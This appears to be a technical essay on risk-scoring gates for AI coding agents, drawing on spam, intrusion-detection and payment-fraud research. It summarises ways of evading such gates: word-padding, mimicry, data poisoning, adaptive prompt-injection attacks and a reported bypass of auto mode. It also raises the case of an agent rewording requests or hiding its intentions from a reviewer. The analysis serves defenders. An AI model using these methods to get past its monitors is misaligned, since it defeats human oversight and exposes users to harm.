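When auto mode blocks a harmless action, it doesn't necessarily interrupt anyone. Anthropic says a false block leads to a single retry. Suppose letting a dangerous action through costs $500 on average. If a false block takes up $10 of a person's time, the gate should block any action with more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If a false block costs five cents in computing and delay, that threshold falls to about 0.01%.

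Whether auto mode's second stage is worthwhile depends on these invented costs. At the assumed base rate, the first stage alone would produce about 850 false blocks and 0.7 misses per 10,000 actions, compared with 40 and 1.7 for both stages together. The second stage therefore prevents about 810 false blocks but adds about one miss. If false blocks cost $10 each, it saves about $8,100 and loses about $500. If they cost five cents each, it saves only about $40 and still loses about $500, so the gate would cost less without it.

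But a false block sometimes does more than make the agent retry. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after 20 blocks in a session. An agent would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions at a false-block rate of 8.5%, compared with 5,000 at a rate of 0.4%. Some harmless actions have no good substitute, so blocking them leaves the task unfinished. The expected harm from a false block is therefore the retry plus the risk of these worse outcomes, and that risk grows as the gate becomes stricter.

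Retries can also undo a correct block. If an agent tries a dangerous action in three different ways, and each has an independent 17% chance of getting past the gate, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

The attempts probably aren't independent, since a classifier that has recognised a danger once is likely to recognise it again. The agent may also choose a safer route or stop to ask, as Codex did after all seven denials in OpenAI's sample. A retry therefore adds little risk only if the agent treats a block as a reason to change course rather than an obstacle to get around.

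### How misses accumulate

Axelsson saw little cause for concern in the events that raise no alarm, because nearly all of them are harmless. The same is true of any single action that an agent gate allows. In the example with 10 dangerous actions, only about one allowed action in 6,000 is dangerous. But agents take many actions. If b is the base rate and m is the miss rate, the chance of at least one miss in N independent actions is

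1 − (1 − bm)^N

The table assumes again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous.

| Number of actions | 17% miss rate | 7% miss rate | 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16% | 7% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 50% | 10% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 99.9% | 63% |

If twenty developers each ran an agent that took 500 actions a day, the agents would take 10,000 actions a day in total. The gate would need a miss rate of about 0.5% to keep the chance of at least one miss over those actions below 5%.

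Real dangers tend to cluster, because one vague request can lead an agent to take several unauthorised actions in a row. Clustering doesn't change the average number of misses, but it concentrates them in fewer sessions, so fewer days have misses and those days have more of them.

The formula depends only on the product of b and m. Halving the number of dangerous actions an agent attempts therefore reduces the risk about as much as halving the share of them that the gate misses. Users can lower b by making their requests more specific.

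## What happens when attackers adapt to the score?

The calculations about accumulating misses treat a gate's miss rate as fixed. That is reasonable for accidents, because an agent that deletes the wrong branch usually isn't trying to get past the gate. But an attacker can look for dangerous actions that the gate scores as safe and use only those, which raises the miss rate without any change to the gate. This has long been a problem for email filters. Researchers first applied learned scores to spam in 1998, and spammers soon began writing messages to get past them.

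### Spam filtering as a game

Many early filters used a method called naive Bayes. The filter learns from labelled email how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate messages, and gives the word a weight:

weight = log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

A spam filter that scores words gives "Viagra" a positive weight and gives a word that mostly appears in ordinary correspondence a negative one. It adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Because the score is a sum, a spammer can leave "Viagra" in and cancel out its weight by adding enough ordinary words.

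Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated this as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer gains G from a message that gets through, but each change to the message has a cost. The spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, at a total cost of W, and makes them only if

W < G

The team tested this on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481.

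Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that expects the disguise. If x is an original spam message and A(x) is what the spammer turns it into, the probability that a piece of spam arrives as x′ is

P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

The revised filter treats a message full of words that strongly suggest legitimate mail as suspicious if removing a few of them would reveal spam. It missed 93 spam messages, about as many as the ordinary filter had missed before the spammer adapted. It blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter had blocked two.

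The recovery depends on the generous assumptions that the filter is built with knowledge of the spammer's costs and strategy, and that the spammer doesn't know the filter has changed. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, the game never settled. Words that spammers overused stopped being evidence of legitimate email, so spammers dropped them, and the words then became evidence of legitimate email again.

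### Blending in

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek studied how much a spammer needs to know about a filter to get past it. They trained two filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up weights, but maximum entropy training sets the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

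| What the spammer can do | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from public collections of text and spam | 112 words | 149 words |
| Send about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| Send about 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

Adding random dictionary words to spam messages made them look more like spam. Adding words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam disguised the messages well, even without any feedback from the filter. Spammers did much better when they could send test messages, although they learned only whether the filter had blocked each one.

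The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less ordinary spam than naive Bayes, but it was much easier to defeat once the spammer could test it, because it gave some words very large weights. A gate's error rate on ordinary traffic can therefore be a poor guide to how well it resists an attacker.

Lowd and Meek considered making the filter's answers slightly random, but a spammer can get around this by repeating each test and averaging the results. They found only frequent retraining effective. Their attacks had reduced the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and 99.9%, but after retraining on examples of the attacks, both filters blocked about as much as they had originally. This works only if the defender retrains faster than spammers find new words, and Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that the defender can.

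Intruders can blend in too. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied pH, an anomaly detector that learns which short sequences of requests a program normally makes to the operating system. Let A be the set of sequences that raise no alarm and M the set that achieve the intruder's goal. An undetected intrusion is possible if and only if the two sets overlap:

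A ∩ M ≠ ∅

Wagner and Soto took a known intrusion that the detector pH caught and wrote software to search for an equivalent that pH would accept. The first search found none. They then replaced a few steps with others that would serve an intruder equally well, and within hours they had a version that raised no alarm. They checked this version against the learned profile but didn't carry out the intrusion. The experiment covered only one intrusion, one program and one detector, so it shows that mimicry is possible but not how often it would succeed.

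The same condition applies to an agent gate, with A as the set of actions the gate allows. If a company can define M precisely, it can use a solver to search for overlap between M and the actions its Cedar rules allow. The profile pH learned was also small enough to search in less than a second, so a defender could have found the weakness before an attacker did. Nobody knows how to search everything a large language model would approve. Testers can look for actions in the overlap, but some may exist even if they find none.

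### Corrupting the training data

Retraining a risk score gives attackers another way to manipulate it, if they can supply some of the data it learns from. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, calls this data poisoning and distinguishes it from designing inputs to fool a finished classifier.

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on SpamBayes, a popular naive Bayes-like filter. The attacker sends messages filled with ordinary words. The recipient correctly marks them as spam, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam. When the attacker's messages made up 1% of 10,000 training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. A user who keeps losing legitimate mail may well switch the filter off, letting all the spam through. The attack was less subtle than the 1% suggests, because the attacker's messages were very long.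 At 2% of the training messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the others combined.

A more targeted attack can suppress a single message. For example, a contractor who wants a customer to miss a rival's bid could send the customer spam containing the rival's name and products. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 legitimate messages, adding 300 attack messages to a training set of 5,000. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified it 60% of the time.

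They also tested a defence that measures how each new message would affect the filter's accuracy and excludes harmful messages from training. In a small test, it caught every message from the broad attack without excluding any ordinary spam. It failed against the targeted attack, whose effect may not appear until the rival's bid arrives.

### Why spam filtering works anyway

According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from December 2024, says Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users. If 10 million a minute is 99.9% of the total, about 14 million unwanted messages still get through each day, or roughly one per user every six months.

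Google's percentage doesn't include legitimate mail that Gmail blocks by mistake. It is also an average over all spam, much of which is easy to catch. Hearn (2014), in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto*, recalls that networks of hijacked computers sent enormous volumes of spam, but that this spam was the easiest kind to filter. A skilled spammer's success rate could be far above 0.1% without changing the average much.

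Hearn spent about four and a half years on Gmail's abuse team. Gmail used written text patterns only as a last resort, partly because they were easy to get wrong. One pattern discarded the mail of an Italian woman whose first and last names, run together, contained "viagra". The main filter gave each sender a reputation from 0 to 100, based largely on users' reports. A reputation of 70 meant about 30% of the sender's mail was spam.

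Speed mattered as much as accuracy. The first version of the system took hours to update reputations, so spammers could finish a campaign before their scores fell. Google replaced it with one that updated continuously, and Hearn thinks even a three-minute delay would be too long. Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from day to day, so a filter trained only on yesterday's documents would soon be out of date. According to 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024), a newer language model helps block 20% more spam and reviews 1,000 times as much user-reported spam each day as before.

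Gmail also combined many signals and kept most of them secret. It tracked reputations for sending addresses, domains, links and other features, and a bad reputation spread from one to another. For example, a new address that sent a link with a bad reputation got a bad reputation too. A spammer therefore had to replace everything at once, without knowing everything that Gmail measured. The link was especially hard to disguise because it had to lead customers to the spammer's shop.

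Google's defences against automated sign-ups raised the attacker's cost, which Dalvi and colleagues call W, by roughly quadrupling the black-market price of Gmail accounts, from $25 to about $100 per thousand. They also protected the user reports, because spammers had been opening accounts to mark their own messages as "not spam". Spam earns so little per message that a modest increase in cost can make a campaign unprofitable, even if the filter still has weaknesses.

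A spam filter's mistakes also do the recipient little harm. The recipient can delete a missed spam message in a second and can usually recover a legitimate message from the spam folder. Dalvi and colleagues considered it 10 to 1,000 times as bad to block a legitimate message as to miss a piece of spam. With their figures, a filter should block a message only if it is at least 85% likely to be spam at the low end of that range, or 99.8% at the high end.

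### Do agents have the same advantages?

A false block may only force the agent to retry, while a miss can send money to a thief or publish a password, so the gate should block at a much lower probability of danger than a spam filter would. A spammer also needs huge numbers of deliveries, but someone who attacks the invoice agent might profit from a single payment and can afford to spend much more on getting it approved.

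Agent gates also get weaker feedback than spam filters do. People see the spam that reaches them, whereas a user whose agent has leaked a file may see only a finished task. Approvals make poor training labels because users approve nearly every permission prompt. Companies that host the gate's model can at least update it for everyone at once, as Gmail does. If criminals use the same attack on thousands of customers, some victims will probably notice and report it, but an attack written for one company may never be reported.

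Secrecy offers limited protection. Anyone can install Claude Code or Codex and practise against a private copy. The gate stops a session after repeated denials, which limits guessing in the victim's session but not in the attacker's own tests. Trębacz and colleagues note that Auto-review's code is open source. The weights of the underlying models remain secret, but attackers may not need them, since Lowd and Meek's spammer needed only the filter's verdicts.

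Combining signals is the easiest advantage for engineers to reproduce. An attacker can easily reword a request, but some facts are hard to change. A thief who wants money from the invoice agent has to name a bank account they can use, just as a spammer has to include a working link. Checking the account against the company's ledger makes the invoice's wording much less important. Anthropic's auto mode now makes a similar check on whether the destination of uploaded code is public, private or trusted.

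### Defences that failed

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from obtaining forbidden content. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the papers that introduced those defences had mostly reported rates near zero.

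Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against adaptive attacks. Two of the defences had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. Against a third, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Four of the 12 were separate detectors that judge text as safe or unsafe, which makes them the closest to a learned gate. Attackers beat three of these detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the detectors couldn't have caught many of these attacks without blocking much more harmless text.

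One comparison suggests that secrecy helps little. Attacks on a defence that relied on information hidden from the attacker succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the design and 95% when the attacker knew all of it.

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. A defence that passes a strong automated test can therefore still fail against people.

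The defences still have some value. Nasr and colleagues say that detectors can stop unsophisticated attacks, and they chose not to study how hard each defence was to break. An attack that takes days of computing may not be worth the expense against an agent that can spend only $20. The 12 defences didn't include Claude Code's auto mode or Codex's Auto-review, which both came later. But the study is a strong reason to distrust a low attack success rate measured only on a fixed set of attacks.

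### What can 720 failed attacks prove?

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic had commissioned, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against several models. Anthropic hadn't seen the scenarios. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, 5.83% did. (OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures.)

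The zero is weak evidence that auto mode stops attacks, because the attacks almost never worked without it. With permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models and 720 attempts on each, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. The result is mainly evidence that the models themselves resisted these attacks. The Codex figures are more informative about a gate. The success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review, which suggests that the reviewer and its sandbox together prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

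A result of zero still leaves room for a positive success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit, at 95% confidence, of

p ≈ 3/n

For 720 attempts, the limit is about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario aren't independent, since an attack that fails once will probably fail again for the same reason. Treating the 72 scenarios as the sample gives a limit of about 4%. The appropriate limit is probably between those figures.

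Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the test. The scenarios were new to the tested models, but nobody had adapted them to those models or to auto mode.

In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode in about 80% of a small number of runs, as Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Both results can be true. The 720 attempts were all prompt injections, and Willison later accepted a reader's point that Rehberger's attack wasn't one in the usual sense. The two rates also measure different things. If s(a) is the success rate of attack a, a fixed test estimates

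the average of s(a) over the attacks in the test

while an attacker who has time to search tries to find

the maximum of s(a) over all possible attacks

Suppose one in 100,000 possible attacks works 80% of the time and the rest never work. A test of 72 attacks chosen at random would have less than a 0.1% chance of including one that works. An attacker who finds one can reuse it and share it with others.

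Fixed tests are still useful for comparing versions of a gate and for estimating how well it stops people who reuse known attacks. Adaptive tests are more demanding, but they can't establish the maximum success rate of attacks either, because a better attacker may come along. Nasr and colleagues say the most evaluators can do is try as hard as possible to break a defence and fail.

This is consistent with OpenAI's refusal to promise deterministic guarantees for its own reviewer, Auto-review, which Trębacz and colleagues describe as trading determinism for expressivity. They add that the adversary could be the agent itself. A model that strategically hides its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk, including monitoring the model's private reasoning.

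To defend against outside attackers, Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access and keeping passwords and other credentials out of their reach. Willison agrees. An attacker who fools the gate still can't use the agent to steal a password it has no access to.

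## What does payment fraud teach about scores that drift?

A gate can become less accurate even if nobody tries to fool it, because the actions it scores change while the model stays the same. Payment companies have long experience with this problem. They use learned scores to block purchases in real time, and find out weeks or months later which allowed payments were fraudulent.

### From click to decision

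Stripe processes online payments for other businesses and scores them for fraud with a system called Radar. According to *How we built it*, a Stripe engineer's account from 2023, when a customer clicks "purchase", Radar assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of the payment in less than 100 milliseconds, then lets it through, blocks it or sends it for an extra security check. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, a Stripe manager, gives examples of these characteristics. They include whether the customer's internet address is in the country that issued the card, and how many times the card was declined in the past day.

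Stripe Radar scores payments from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Radar by default blocks payments scoring 75 or more. It allows those scoring 65 to 74 but marks them as elevated risk so the merchant can review them. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* defines the score as the probability that a payment leads to a fraud dispute or a fraud warning from the card's issuer. If the score is well calibrated, the default blocks only payments that are at least three times as likely to be fraudulent as honest.

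Merchants can add their own written rules, such as blocking any payment above $1,000 if the customer's internet address and card come from different countries (The Next Web, 2018). For medium-risk payments, Radar can request 3-D Secure, an extra check by the customer's bank. The bank usually needs nothing more from the customer, but it can ask for proof of identity if something looks unusual. Once the payment passes this check, the bank typically bears the cost of any fraud instead of the merchant.

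A payment that Radar allows can still be declined by the customer's bank, so Radar is mostly a restrict-only gate. In Stripe's example, a payment goes ahead if an error prevents Radar from scoring it, whereas Claude Code doesn't run an action without a usable verdict. Stripe's choice makes sense when only about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, because stopping every unscored payment would block about 999 legitimate payments for each fraudulent one.

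Stripe reports that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Of a million payments, about 1,000 would be fraudulent, and Radar would wrongly block about 1,000 others. Even if it caught every fraudulent payment, only about half of its blocks would be correct.

Stripe is retiring the default rule that blocks high scores. Merchants instead choose to favour protection, revenue or a balance of the two, and separate models set the thresholds. Another control blocks more payments while Stripe detects an attack on the merchant, then returns to normal. These thresholds can follow changes in fraud only if Stripe can measure how much fraud there is.

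### When 2% comes to mean 8%

Suppose the invoice company lets its agent pay any invoice that scores below 5%. When engineers trained the model, 20 of every 1,000 payments scored at 2% were fraudulent. A year later, 80 of every 1,000 payments with that score are fraudulent, a change known as calibration drift. The agent still pays all 1,000 because neither the score nor the threshold has changed, although a correct score of 8% would have blocked them.

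A 5% threshold makes sense if a fraudulent payment costs 19 times as much as a needless delay, for example $190 compared with $10. Paying all 1,000 invoices used to cost $3,800 in fraud, while holding them would have cost $9,800 in delays to honest suppliers. Now paying them costs $15,200, while holding them would cost $9,200. Under its unchanged policy, the company still pays them all, even though that is now the more expensive choice.

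*Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of drift. Let X be the characteristics of a payment and Y indicate whether it is fraudulent. Real drift between times t and t + 1 means that

pₜ₊₁(Y | X) ≠ pₜ(Y | X)

In virtual drift, these probabilities stay the same, but some kinds of payment become more common. For example, customers may buy more expensive gifts in December. If these purchases are no more likely to be fraudulent than they were in June, the scores remain correct, though more payments may cross the threshold.

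Customers can also cause real drift. If people start using AI agents to shop, many honest purchases may come from data centres abroad. A foreign internet address would then be weaker evidence of fraud. A model trained on older purchases would score these customers too high and block too many of them.

Attackers cause the opposite error when they learn to imitate payments with low scores. Stripe says fraud on its network was once mainly purchases with stolen cards, but a growing share is now card testing, in which criminals rapidly try many cards to see which ones work. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) adds that fraudsters occasionally retry old methods to check whether the system still catches them. A model retrained only on recent fraud may no longer catch those methods.

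When only the base rate of fraud changes, every payment's odds of fraud change by the same factor, as in Elkan's correction. If the base rate rises from 2% to 8%, that factor is about 4.3. The table compares this case with an attack that imitates only payments scored at 2%.

| Model's score | Actual fraud after a rise in the base rate | Actual fraud after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 1% |
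| 2% | 8% | 8% |
| 10% | 32% | 10% |

If the base rate has changed, the model still ranks payments correctly, so the company can restore its original policy by lowering the threshold from 5% to about 1.2%. After the attack, the lower threshold would stop the thieves, but it would also stop payments that the model correctly scores at 3% or 4%. To avoid that, the company needs a model that can distinguish the thieves' payments from the ones they imitate.

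In practice, several changes happen at once. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* says companies need better ways to distinguish fraudsters' gradual adaptation from the sudden shifts that follow a change to the platform. According to *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), most research on card fraud identifies drift only after errors increase. That paper instead measures changes in the characteristics of Belgian card payments from March to May 2015. This comparison can give an early warning because it doesn't require knowing which payments were fraudulent. For the same reason, it can't detect when payments that look the same as before have become more likely to be fraudulent.

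### Labels that arrive late

A cardholder may take weeks to notice a fraudulent payment and dispute it. In Manapat's example, engineers who launch a model on 31 December train it on payments up to the end of September and test it on payments from October. They leave out November and December because many of the disputes over those payments haven't arrived yet. Even the newest payments in the test are therefore two months old at launch.

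In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues used more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent, to study the effects of this delay. In the system they describe, written rules block payments in real time. A learned model then scores the payments that went through, and investigators call the holders of the most suspicious cards. If a cardholder confirms a fraud, the company blocks the card.

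The learned score is only advisory here, but it determines which payments get labels quickly. The researchers assumed investigators could check 100 cards a day. For other payments, the company waits a set period for disputes, then counts every undisputed payment as honest. A fraud that the cardholder overlooks therefore enters the training data labeled as honest.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how much the delay in getting labels matters by training two models on payments from a similar number of days. One used the past week's payments, as if every label were already known, and the other used payments a week older. The model with the newer data did better on every measure, which suggests that a week was long enough for the patterns to change.

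The investigators' labels are fresh but unrepresentative, because they cover mostly payments that the model already considered risky. A model trained only on those labels was good at choosing which cards to investigate but by far the worst at ranking payments in general. The researchers got more precise alerts by training one model on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed ones, then averaging their estimates:

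P(fraud) = ½ P(fraud, from investigated payments) + ½ P(fraud, from delayed labels)

They tested this method on ten artificial streams of payments, each joining two non-consecutive months so that behaviour changed abruptly in the middle. After the change, the share of investigated cards that proved fraudulent fell by 7.7% with the combined method, which uses both kinds of label, and by 12.5% with delayed labels alone.

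A standard correction for unrepresentative data made the results worse. It gives less weight to examples that were especially likely to enter the sample. Here those were the riskiest payments, so the correction reduced the influence of the frauds that mattered most for training the model. The correction worked when the researchers chose payments at random from those above €500, because the choice no longer depended on the model's risk scores.

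### What a blocked payment hides

When a gate blocks a payment, there is no charge to dispute. The company can count the frauds it let through, but it can't tell how many of its blocks were correct. A few honest customers will complain, but others will shop elsewhere, as a thief would, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that a block was correct.

Blocking also removes evidence from the next model's training data. Manapat describes engineers retraining a fraud model after a year, with the same method and the same amount of data, and getting much worse results. Manapat attributes most of the decline to the first model, which had blocked so much fraud that the second had little to learn from, but agrees that fraudsters also adapt.

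The remedy is to let a small random share of the suspicious payments go ahead. Manapat illustrates this with invented figures for a million payments, 100,000 of which score above the blocking threshold. The company releases 5% of these and later learns that 4,000 of the 5,000 were fraudulent. Each released payment stands for 20 suspicious ones, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent and a block is correct about 80% of the time. Another 10,000 frauds scored below the threshold and went through. The model's recall, the share of all fraud that it flags, is therefore

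80,000 / (80,000 + 10,000) ≈ 89%

Releasing 4,000 frauds on purpose is expensive, so Manapat recommends releasing more payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. Each released payment then counts 1/r times in the estimates, where r was its probability of being released, so a payment with a one-in-five chance counts five times.

The same records can show how a different threshold or a new model would have performed. In an example with four observed payments, Manapat raises the blocking threshold from 50 to 62. Recall stays at 83%, while the share of blocks that are correct rises from 56% to 100%. With so few payments, those figures only illustrate the arithmetic, but a company with millions of records can compare many models without running a new experiment for each.

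The method assumes that payments are independent, but ten attempts by one thief on the same card are not, so Manapat suggests releasing or blocking the whole session. Rare releases also make the estimates unstable, as happened with Stripe's first ones. If only one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments goes ahead, that payment counts as 10,000. Stripe still changes the reported scores of a small subset of payments to measure its models and collect data for new ones.

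### The EU's conditional exemption

European law generally requires strong authentication for online payments, which means customers must prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets payment providers skip this check if their analysis finds that a payment is low-risk. The exemption is a granting gate within written limits, because a favourable risk assessment removes a check the customer would otherwise face.

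A provider can use the exemption only if the amount is within a set limit and real-time analysis finds no warning signs, such as abnormal spending. The official text on EUR-Lex also lists factors that providers must monitor, including stolen credentials, known fraud scenarios and signs of malware. The last condition concerns the provider's record. Its fraud rate for that type of payment must not exceed a reference rate, which gets stricter as the amount rises. These are the rates that the European Banking Authority proposed in its draft annex, EBA (2017), and that the final regulation adopted:

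| Payments up to | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The regulation's chapter on *Exemptions from strong customer authentication* defines the rate over a rolling 90 days:

fraud rate = value of fraudulent remote payments / value of all remote payments of the same type

Fraudulent payments count toward the total even if the provider recovers the money, and auditors check the calculation. Suppose a provider handles €100 million in remote card payments over 90 days. It may waive authentication for payments up to €100 if fraud is no more than €130,000, and up to €500 if fraud is no more than €10,000. It may not use this exemption for a payment above €500, however good the score or record.

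If a provider's fraud rate exceeds the reference rate for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop using the exemption for payments in that range. It can start again once its fraud rate has been at or below the reference rate for a quarter. Regulators don't have to understand the model or trust its calibration, because the permission depends on how much fraud actually occurs.

This protection works slowly. Suppose a provider's true fraud rate rises overnight from 0.03% to 0.09%. If payment volume is steady, the 90-day average takes 45 days to pass the 0.06% limit, even if victims report every fraud immediately. The provider can then keep using the exemption until the rate has been above the limit for two quarters.

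The average can also hide a problem among the exempted payments themselves. The EBA confirms that the rate covers both authenticated and exempted payments. If a fifth of payments by value are exempt and have a fraud rate of 0.2%, while the rest have a rate of 0.02%, the overall rate is

0.2 × 0.2% + 0.8 × 0.02% = 0.056%

The provider could still waive authentication for payments up to €250, although the fraud rate among its exempted payments is more than three times the reference rate.

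The EU is replacing its wider law on payments, including the provisions on strong authentication. National ambassadors approved a negotiated text in April 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee backed the new Payment Services Regulation on 1 December, and Parliament's final vote is due on 14 December. The 2018 regulation still applies.

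The new law would also make banks refund customers who are deceived by fraudsters posing as their bank, subject to conditions, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Strong authentication offers little protection against such fraud because the real customer approves the payment.

### Drift without disputes

For an agent gate, the closest equivalent to a sudden platform change is a new version of the agent's model. Many users' agents may then start behaving differently on the same day. The developer may also update the gate's own model, as Anthropic did after Apollo Research's tests. Error rates that a company measured before either update may not apply afterward.

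New tools can change what a familiar action does. When an agent can write only to a private folder, saving a file is usually harmless. If the company later connects that folder to its public website, the same tool call publishes the file. A score trained on the old actions would then be too low, and a fixed rule that allowed all writes to the folder would be wrong for the same reason.

Language-model gates such as Claude Code's classifier may be less sensitive than fraud models to some kinds of drift, because a written description of permanent deletion doesn't become outdated when shopping habits change. A plain yes-or-no verdict also has no stated probability that could become miscalibrated. The gate's miss and false-block rates can still change if users make vaguer requests or agents attempt subtler harm.

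Such a change is harder to notice with agents than with card payments because companies have fewer confirmed incidents to learn from. Suppose a company knows the outcomes of only 50 actions that its gate scored at a 2% risk of harm. It expects one to prove harmful, and decides to investigate if it finds four or more. If the scores were right, that would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But if the true risk had risen to 8%, the company would find fewer than four, and so miss the change, about 43% of the time.

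Agents also have no equivalent of the card statement, which lists payments for cardholders to check, or of the card issuers' deadline for disputes. A password that an agent leaks may cause harm years later. If a company copied the card industry's practice of counting undisputed payments as honest, it could train its gate to treat undetected leaks as safe.

Random exemptions are only partly suitable for AI agents. A payment company can decide how much fraud it is willing to pay for, but no sensible company would let an agent delete a live database to check whether blocking the action was correct. A company could instead have experts review a random sample of blocked actions, or run some of them in a sandbox, as CAPER does with shell commands.

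The company also has to sample the actions its gate allows to find the dangerous ones it missed. At the error rates and base rate assumed earlier, experts would have to review about 6,000 randomly chosen allowed actions, on average, to find one miss. They could find more by concentrating on actions that scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results as Manapat does. Engineers can't identify those actions if the gate records only "allow" or "block", so those who want to measure drift have a reason to keep the numerical score whenever the model can provide one.

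## Can a decision made by a score be explained and audited?

A saved score helps engineers measure drift over thousands of actions, but it doesn't explain any one of them. Suppose the invoice company's gate approves the new supplier's $1,800 invoice, which turns out to be fake. An auditor may want a record of what happened, a way to reproduce the decision, what actually caused it, and proof of what the gate will refuse in future. The kind of gate determines how many of these the auditor can get.

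| | Written rules | Numeric score with a threshold | Language model's verdict with a stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same decision again | Yes, from the saved rules and facts | Yes, if the company keeps the model | Not reliably, if another company hosts the model |
| True cause | Software can work out every cause | Changing the inputs shows what mattered | The stated reason may be wrong |
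| Proof of future refusals | Yes, in terms of the facts the rules use | Only for simple models | No, only estimated error rates |

### Keeping a record

Engineers can build any gate to keep a good record. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, a tool that logs the agent's instructions, everything the model received before each call, every tool call and every change to the agent's files. Researchers can then look up what the agent saw instead of guessing from the result. A gate's log also needs the score, the threshold and the rules in force at the time.

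Many organisations lack such records. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), fewer than half of the security executives surveyed could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access or what they were allowed to do. Okta sells software for managing such access. Both surveys rely on what respondents believe about their own systems, which nobody checked against the logs.

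A log can also be wrong. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, examined 2,957 recorded runs of agents on made-up financial tasks. For Anthropic's models, the logs recorded a temperature of zero, although the software had never sent a temperature setting. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in a model's reply, it filled in a default, such as "investigate". The log didn't mark the substitution, so an auditor would have thought the model had made that decision.

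### Replaying the decision

To replay a decision made by written rules, an auditor needs the rules, the request and the facts as they stood at the time. The answer may differ if, for example, the auditor uses today's list of approved suppliers. Replaying a decision made by a numeric score also requires the model's weights, the threshold and the code that calculates the inputs. A company that runs its own fraud model can save all of this.

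To audit a language model's verdict, an auditor needs the exact model version, the gate's instructions, the full input, the sampling settings and the code that turns the reply into "allow" or "block". If the model can look things up, as Codex's reviewer can, the auditor also needs the results of those lookups. Khatchadourian recommends recording both the settings engineers requested and the settings the software actually sent, and warns that fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same output from a hosted model.

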